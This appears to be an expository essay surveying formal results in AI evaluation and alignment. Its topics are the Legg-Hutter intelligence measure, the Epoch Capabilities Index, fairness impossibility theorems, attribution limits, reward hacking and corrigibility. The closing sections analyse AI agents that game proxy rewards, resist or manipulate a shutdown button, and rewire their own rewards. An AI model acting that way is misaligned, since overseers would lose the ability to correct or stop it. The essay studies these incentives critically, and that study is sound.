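One such assumption might be that people want what they say they want when they are calm. If Dana calmly says she would like to eat less chocolate, this assumption favours the explanation that she is weak-willed. Her words would not be enough without the assumption, because speaking is part of her behaviour, and if her planning were fully reversed, she would say the opposite of what she wants. The assumption could also be wrong, and her behaviour could never show whether it is. The common assumption that people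 make only random errors is especially risky. Dana eats the chocolate every time she sees it, so a system that relied on this assumption would conclude that she wants it.

Evidence from inside an agent can separate some explanations that behaviour cannot. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand against Bob, who has been playing confidently. She calls (matches his bet). She may want to win the money, or be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. One algorithm for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls if it is *below* 50%. Both algorithms call in this hand, but reading them shows the difference.

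Alice's algorithm is easy to read because its variables have names such as "cards" and "win". A neural network has no such labels, so researchers have to find out what its parts do. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, argue for methods that test causes directly. One is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity recorded on a different input, then checks whether the output changes. If a researcher could find and alter an agent's internal reward in this way, a rational agent would change its choices, but an agent that follows a fixed habit would not.

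This experiment would still not distinguish the rational explanation from the perverse one. Suppose a network calculates a number for each action and picks the action with the highest number. The same circuit fits both an agent maximising a reward and an agent perversely minimising a reward with the opposite sign. This doesn't matter for predicting an AI system, because both descriptions imply the same choices. But an assistant deciding what would be good for Dana would need a normative assumption even if it had a complete record of her brain activity.

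## Scoring general intelligence with a single number

A tester can test an agent's capability, rather than its goals, by setting a goal and measuring how well the agent achieves it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns this idea into a formula that gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1. The paper defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

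### Legg and Hutter's measure

An environment is anything an agent can interact with, such as a game or a puzzle. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, then sees the coins and earns a dollar if the guess was right. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

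- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer can simulate and whose total reward is at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, here the length in bits of its shortest program on a chosen reference machine. The machine must be a universal Turing machine, meaning one that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

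There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think using Occam's razor is part of intelligence and that a test should reward it.

A toy version has three environments and two agents. One agent is a simple learner that repeats whatever has earned rewards, and the other is a chess program.

| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
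|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing the same button | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Play chess | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.45 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.65, and the chess program scores 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.2. Legg and Hutter likewise consider Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, too narrow to score well.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its observations, weights each one as in the formula, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

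Nobody can compute the measure, its value depends on a convention, and it may give the most weight to environments that don't matter.

### Why program length is incomputable

The proof resembles the paradox of "the smallest number that no phrase under fifteen words describes", which is itself a ten-word phrase. Suppose a program called Length could compute K for any string of bits. A programmer could then write another program that goes through all strings, shortest first, and outputs the first one whose K is more than a million. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of up to a million bits.

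The new program consists of Length and a few extra lines. If it is 50,000 bits long, it outputs a string that no program under a million bits can output, which is a contradiction. If Length is longer than a million bits, the programmer can choose a higher threshold, since even an enormous number takes only a few bits to write. So Length cannot exist. The proof also covers environments, because Legg and Hutter number them and define K(μ) as the complexity of the number.

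The length of any program that describes an environment is an upper limit on K. Confirming that no shorter program describes the environment would require knowing what every shorter program outputs, including those that may never stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable". A computer can produce estimates that converge on the true score, but cannot determine how close they are.

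A tester can avoid computing K by testing the agent in randomly generated environments, as Legg and Hutter suggest. One method is to write programs for the reference machine by tossing a coin for each bit. A given program of n bits then turns up with probability 2^(−n), so simple environments are more common in the sample. The resulting weights are not exactly those in the formula, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat the two versions as equivalent. Hoeffding's inequality gives the accuracy of the estimated average reward, as it does for failure rates. Some programs run forever without responding, so the tester also needs a time limit, which slightly changes the quantity being measured.

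Legg and Veness built a practical intelligence test by sampling programs from one simple reference machine. They acknowledge that the result still depends on the choice of machine, and a larger sample would not change that.

### Changing the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Chess takes many lines of code in most languages, but only one command in a language that has chess built in. Legg and Hutter point out that switching reference machines adds at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines to K. But each added bit halves a weight, so if the translator is 100 bits long, the switch can change weights by a factor of up to 2^100.

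In the toy example, two bits are enough to reverse the ranking without changing either agent. On a machine with chess built in, K might be 1 for chess, 2 for alternating buttons and 3 for pressing the same button. The learner then scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/4 + 0 = 0.3125, while the chess program scores 0.1/8 + 0.1/4 + 1/2 = 0.5375.

Leike and Hutter prove an extreme case of this. In their example environment, the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, so an agent scores above 0.999 if its first action is right and below 0.001 if it is wrong. If AIXI's weights come from an ordinary machine, a hostile tester can look up its first action and make that the one that leads to hell.

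Another of their environments behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but permanently stops giving reward if the agent deviates. By giving this environment enough weight, a tester can bring the policy's score as close to the maximum as they like. This works for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing. Conversely, a version of AIXI that takes its own weights from such a machine can score close to the minimum on the ordinary measure.

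The choice of machine matters less for prediction than for action. A predictor with badly chosen weights makes a limited number of extra mistakes before the evidence corrects it. But an agent that expects disaster if it tries anything new may never try it, and so never gets the evidence that would correct it.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. Leike and Hutter's machines are contrived, so their theorems don't refute this. But it is hard to define which machines are natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but proved that the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard one, but someone has to choose the standard, and the rule may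 not exclude much. A machine rigged to favour one policy needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary program when the margin ε in the proof is 0.001.

Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment recreates that situation and rewards only the choice of the agent that seemed worse. Any single score for general intelligence therefore depends on how much weight each environment gets. Such a score can still be useful if everyone agrees on the weights in advance, just as a price index is useful even though it depends on the goods chosen.

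### Environments that may not matter

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, its weights might not suit anyone's purpose. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex. The exact cutoff depends on the machine, but every machine has one because the weights add up to at most 1. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. Any realistic description of a hospital would be far longer, so an agent's performance there would hardly affect its score.

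*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for weighting those environments. The razor is more persuasive as advice to an agent that knows nothing about its environment. A hospital choosing an AI system, however, knows where the system will work and can give the most weight to tasks like its own.

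### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In practice, evaluators replace the infinite set of environments with a list of benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 59 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A simple average would not work because most models have been run on only some of the benchmarks, and the older ones are too easy to show differences between the newest models.

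The index instead borrows a method from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its score on the index, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model scores 50% when C equals D. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the known results.

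Benchmark results do not determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 165 is therefore ahead of GPT-5 by three-quarters of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but it is not 10% more capable than GPT-5.

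The choice of benchmarks can change the order of the models, although this convention cannot. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though no model's answers would change. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a real reversal like the one in the toy example. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks. Scores also change as new results arrive, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists Fable 5.1 at 166.

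Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do, but they defend the index because it predicts well. In their version, with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, a model's capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks it can complete by how long they take people. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median was 62%. One number predicts this well because current models that do better on one test usually do better on others. If one model beats another on every benchmark in a set, it ranks higher under any average that gives each benchmark a positive weight. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that no model can beat another in every computable environment, but one can easily beat another on each of 59 benchmarks.

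The index is a weaker guide to performance on tasks that are unlike benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models earned 65% of the available marks on average. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores overstate usefulness for several reasons: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for the tests, and many tests compare models with earlier models rather than with people. In a later round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

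### Consistency on easy questions

Epoch AI uses each model's best result across settings, such as how long the model may reason, because the index is meant to capture the upper end of its ability. A user may care more about how often the model fails. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how reliably models answer 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. They ran 18 models six times on every question, then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each.

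| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers to a question had to be right. If their errors had fallen at random across questions, the second figure would have been about 60%. It is higher because models tend to fail the same question repeatedly. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants, so most of these failures don't show that a model lacks the skill altogether. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

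Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had answered incorrectly, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they did not repeat the test or try the variants.

The exam also ranks models differently from the index. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead the index, but Astra came first on consistency and Fable 5.2 came ninth. Refusals explain only a little of the gap. If every refusal and cut-off answer had counted as correct, Fable 5.2 would have risen only to eighth place, with 76.9%.

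## Desirable properties that cannot hold together

Some combinations of desirable properties are impossible for every system, even though each property is attainable alone. By contrast, when one AI model is ahead on capability and behind on consistency, a later model could still lead on both. The classic impossibility result is Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Similar theorems apply to risk scores, explanations, reasoning systems, reward functions, agents that accept correction, and verifiers.

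### Risk scores that are fair to two groups

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were correct and that the second leads to the first. The argument uses four quantities:

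- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- The precision, PPV, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk label.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk label.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and pN(1 − FNR) of them have a high-risk label. For each of these correct labels there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the number of incorrect labels by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

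FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend. The tool labels 400 of them high-risk, but it also labels 100 of the 500 who don't reoffend high-risk, so its false positive rate is 20%. In group B the base rate is 20%, so 200 people reoffend. The tool labels 160 of them high-risk, along with 40 of the 800 who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 5%. A person who won't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B.

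In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because the false negative rate was also lower for Black defendants.

A developer can equalise any two of the three measures by giving up the third:

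| Measure allowed to differ | Precision (A / B) | False negatives (A / B) | False positives (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 5% |
| False negatives | 80% / 80% | 80% / 20% | 5% / 5% |
| Precision | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |

The second row shows the result of randomly discarding three-quarters of the tool's high-risk labels in group A. The third row requires extra false alarms in group B. Both changes make the tool less accurate for one group without helping anyone in the other.

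COMPAS produces scores as well as labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that represent probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups.* Of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% reoffend.
- *Balance for the negative class.* People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
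- *Balance for the positive class.* People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of people who do. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so with base rates of 50% and 20%,

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

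If the base rates differ, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the scores predict perfectly. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions. These are the only exceptions. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge's estimates.

Chouldechova's identity has one more exception. A tool with a precision of 100% has no false positives, so it can also have the same false negative rate in both groups. But people labelled low-risk would then reoffend at different rates in the two groups, which violates calibration. If the tool missed 20% of the people who reoffend in each group, those rates would be 17% in group A and 5% in group B.

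Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come arbitrarily close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Modest compromises are still possible. With the same precision and false negative rate as before, base rates of 25% and 30% require false positive rates of 6.7% and 8.6%, a gap that many people might accept. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a study of 18 real datasets in which many models were approximately fair by all the criteria once these were loosened slightly.

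When the gap is too large to ignore, the choice of fairness criterion depends on what the score is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for decisions to detain people, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise one error rate, but two people from different groups with the same score may then receive different decisions.

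The remaining option is to change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who respond to the consequences of classification, so an institution can influence base rates through the penalties and benefits it attaches to each label. Changing only the data is less effective. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that researchers resampled hiring data to equalize the groups' base rates. Traditional measures then showed parity, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

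A longer list of criteria cannot certify that a system is fair either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a system that satisfies every criterion on a finite list still violates some other criterion. However, the paper defines criteria very broadly, to include comparisons of the groups' averages for almost any function of the data, whether or not the system uses it. For example, if the data include height and one group is taller on average, the groups violate the criterion "equal average height". The theorem shows that no finite list detects every difference between groups, but many of those differences have nothing to do with fairness.

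### Explanations that add up

A person with a bad score may want to know what would improve it. Feature attribution methods give each feature of an input, such as a loan applicant's income, a number for its contribution to the model's output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are both complete and linear. Complete here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for a comparison group, called the baseline. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.

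Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with both properties can be no better than guessing at simple questions about a model, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. Suppose an applicant earns $50,000 and scores 0.6 on a model that uses only income. Half of the baseline group earns $20,000 and the other half $80,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal 0.6 minus the baseline group's average score.

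| Model | Score at $20,000 | Score at $80,000 | Around $50,000, the score | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2 | 0.6 | rises with income | 0.2 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.6 | falls with income | 0.2 |
| Green | 0.8 | 0.8 | rises with income | −0.2 |

Red and Blue have the same attribution, but a small raise would help the applicant under Red and hurt them under Blue. Red and Green could give identical scores to everyone who earns between $40,000 and $60,000, but their attributions have opposite signs. The attribution is misleading because completeness makes it depend on the scores of people whose incomes are far from the applicant's. Linearity extends the example to models with more features, because a model can ignore the additional features.

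Suppose an auditor uses attributions to test for models like Blue, and the test raises an alarm for every such model with probability at least s. Some models like Red have the same attributions, so the test must also raise a false alarm for them with probability at least s. An auditor who ignored the model and raised an alarm at random with probability s would do just as well. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to include both kinds, such as ReLU networks. If the auditor knows the model is a weighted sum, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the right answer.

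This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The results cast doubt on some real uses of attribution, such as a study of cancer trials in which researchers took values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

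Giving up completeness makes some questions answerable. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes at the applicant's exact income, always shows the effect of a small enough change. For larger changes, the auditor can query the model. For example, entering incomes of $45,000 and $55,000 would distinguish Red from Blue. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries for 10 features would detect more than 90% of the models that respond noticeably to small changes.

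Later work reaches similar conclusions about other kinds of explanation. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might do on other inputs. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because the function can bend immediately after the point where the auditor measured it. They become informative if there is a limit on how sharply the function can bend. For example, suppose an applicant's score rises by 0.01 per extra $1,000 of income, and this rate can change by at most 0.0002 with each $1,000. A raise of $10,000 must then increase the score by between 0.09 and 0.11. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest telling people how stable a model is when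 giving them an explanation.

Rankings of features by importance face a related conflict. If income and rent are closely correlated, one model may rely mainly on income and an equally accurate one mainly on rent. When retraining replaces one of these models with the other, a faithful ranking has to change, so a ranking that stays fixed is wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases, in a proof checked by the program Lean. A ranking can avoid the conflict by giving up completeness and leaving income and rent tied.

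### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

People who can't check a system's reasoning may still rely on it if they believe it never makes mistakes. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that such a system cannot solve every problem that people can. A revised version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, uses these definitions:

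- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts the earlier example of a harmless program that a sound controller has to block. A is an AI system that determines whether programs always stop, and G is a program that loops forever if A answers that G always stops, and stops otherwise. If A is accurate, it cannot answer that G always stops, because G would then loop forever. G therefore stops, and people who trust A can work this out even though A cannot give that answer.

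Trust is less important to this result than the definitions suggest. A answers "don't know" about G whether or not people trust it. If A is deterministic and always finishes, people don't need to trust it to learn that G stops, because they can run G and see. An accurate system of this kind therefore lacks human-level reasoning even if nobody trusts it.

Trust matters when running the program would not settle the question. Panigrahy and Sharan describe another program that stops only if A answers that it never stops. An accurate A never gives that answer, so the program runs forever, but watching it run cannot confirm this. People can prove only that *if* A is accurate, the program never stops, and A may be able to prove this too. To conclude that the program never stops, people have to assume that A is accurate, and the definition counts their conclusion as provably correct. A system could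 therefore lose its human-level status, with no change to its code, because someone started to trust it.

The theorem also doesn't separate people from machines, because a second AI system could make the same assumption about A, like the second controller in the earlier example. People can also be in A's position. Dana cannot correctly answer the question "Will Dana answer 'no' to this question?", but a friend who knows that she will stay silent can. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general.

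One version of the theorem applies to computations of limited length. For any time limit T, there is a program that does not stop within T steps, and people who trust A can prove this in a few lines. But A cannot give the answer if A itself runs for slightly fewer than T steps.

Another version requires a form of calibration instead of perfect accuracy. If A answers "halts" with probability p above zero, the program's true chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that estimates p by running A on the program's own text many times, then loops forever if p appears above one half and stops if p appears below it. If p is 0.8, the program almost never halts, and if p is 0.3, it almost always does. If p is exactly one half, the estimate usually never settles, so the program rarely halts. Each case violates the calibration condition, so a calibrated A never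 answers "halts" on this program, even though the program then halts at least 99% of the time.

The paper's claim that A must always answer "don't know" is slightly too strong. Its definition would also allow A to answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time. More importantly, this form of calibration applies to every program separately, whereas calibration in the usual sense, as with risk scores, is an average over many cases. A system can be wrong about this one program and still be right about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence.

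### Proxy rewards that nobody can game

Developers who train an AI system with rewards often can't specify exactly what they want, so they use a proxy, a reward function that only approximates their goal. In one example of what researchers call reward hacking, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to go in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examined when a proxy reward is guaranteed to be safe. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies where the proxy is higher for one and the true reward is higher for the other. Otherwise the pair of rewards is *unhackable*, and increasing the proxy never lowers the true reward. This is easy to achieve with a *trivial* proxy, which gives every policy the same value, or an *equivalent*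 one, which ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The main theorem concerns stochastic policies, which choose each action with a fixed probability that depends on the current state. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the set of all such policies must be equivalent, so no useful simplification of the true reward is completely safe.

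For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, the proxy is unhackable, because any policy with a higher proxy reward cleans at least one more of the other two rooms, which makes up for neglecting the kitchen. But if the robot cleans each room half the time, switching to cleaning the attic 60% of the time and the kitchen 30% raises the proxy reward from 1 to 1.1 and lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1.4.

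The general proof uses the same idea. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two non-trivial reward functions rank policies differently, some small change to a policy raises its value under one and lowers its value under the other. The set of all stochastic policies always contains two policies that differ by such a change.

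The theorem also applies to any set of policies that contains an "open" region, where all the action probabilities can shift slightly in any direction. Examples are the set of policies that are close to optimal and the set of policies that choose one action in each state at least 99% of the time.

Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, can avoid this problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on a finite set, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They gradually change the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently are tied, and stop before any ranking reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem needs an extra condition, which rules out sets that vary in only one way. With two policies of unequal value, for instance, a non-trivial proxy must either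 agree with the true ranking or reverse it.

The theorem shows that a safe proxy exists, not that a developer will choose it. A proxy that rewards the robot only for the attic is hackable even with deterministic policies, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

A hackable reward function won't necessarily be hacked, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because training may never reach the policies that the proxy misranks. Their definition of hackability also includes harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. A dishwashing robot's reward function is hackable if it gives a low value to a policy that solves climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. The paper concludes that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized", but the second claim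 doesn't follow from the theorem. Its practical advice to test a trained policy before deploying it is still sound.

Weaker guarantees compare a policy with a known reference instead of with every alternative. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which the proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, and hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the original definition to only two policies, the reference and the one that maximises the proxy. If the proxy is unhackable on that pair and the proxy-maximising policy scores higher on the proxy, that policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference.

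An agent with a perfect reward function may still misjudge which policies are better if it plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that an inaccurate model reverses the ranking of some policies unless the model is trivial or ranks every policy correctly. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not always prevent these reversals. But if the agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, developers can guarantee that no reversal exceeds a chosen tolerance.

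## Guaranteeing that an agent accepts correction and agrees with people

Developers who can't be sure that they have given an AI system the right goal need to be able to correct it later. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not act to prevent them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why agents may not be corrigible by default. An agent can usually achieve its current goal better if nobody switches it off or changes that goal. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and correction, even if it understands that its designers intended something else.

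### Five conditions for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues study an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions for its utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
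4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Satisfying the second condition can make the third harder to satisfy, and vice versa. Suppose an agent earns 10 from its task if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either action reduces what it earns from the task to 9. Its best choice depends on how much it earns for shutting down after a press.

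| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

Soares and colleagues prove that the first trick is always worthwhile if the payoff is low enough, and the second is always worthwhile if it is high enough. In this example, a payoff of 10 removes both incentives because the agent earns the same whether or not it shuts down. But the payoff has to change when the value of the task changes. If the task becomes worth 15 and the payoff stays at 10, making a press less likely is worth 13.6, while leaving the button alone is worth 12.5. An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken button, though Soares and colleagues count such repairs as part of corrigibility.

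Soares et al. (2015) are sceptical of adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, because an agent that would benefit from deceiving its programmers still has a reason to search for a method that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They found no utility function that meets all five of their conditions.

### Nayebi's no-go theorem

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward function can meet all five conditions in every environment of a certain kind. The agent maximises its total discounted reward, and the environments have three features:

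- OFF is an action that shuts the agent down, after which its reward is 0 forever.
- REWIRE is an action that permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophes for people but give the agent a positive reward.

Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step, REWIRE raises the reward to 3, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Continuing the task is therefore worth at most 10, while OFF is worth 0 and REWIRE is worth 30, so the agent rewires itself and has no further reason to do its task. Nayebi also adds a state that gives half the reward of REWIRE and is reachable only through a catastrophe. If the catastrophe lasts one step and gives a reward of 0.1, this route is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 15 = 13.6, which is more than the task is worth.

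Nayebi concludes that the agent violates the second and fifth conditions, but the argument has gaps. An agent that can rewire itself would choose 30 over 13.6, so the catastrophe argument needs an environment without REWIRE. The proof also includes no person and no button, and an agent that doesn't choose OFF when nobody has asked it to shut down is doing what the third condition requires. Because the proof fixes the value of OFF at 0, it also excludes the compensation that worked in the earlier example.

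The rest of the theorem depends heavily on how REWIRE works. The proof assumes that the agent values its future by the rewards it will receive after the change. An agent that judged the change by its present goal, such as delivering parcels, would reject REWIRE because it would deliver fewer parcels afterwards. Soares and colleagues assume this second kind of agent, which resists correction for the same reason it would refuse to rewire itself. In the proof, the higher reward also begins at the moment of rewiring, so the designer can't attach a penalty to the action. With a penalty of 100 at that step, REWIRE would be worth −100 + 0.9 × 30 = −73. The theorem therefore doesn't show that penalties fail, although they have the weakness that Soares and colleagues describe.

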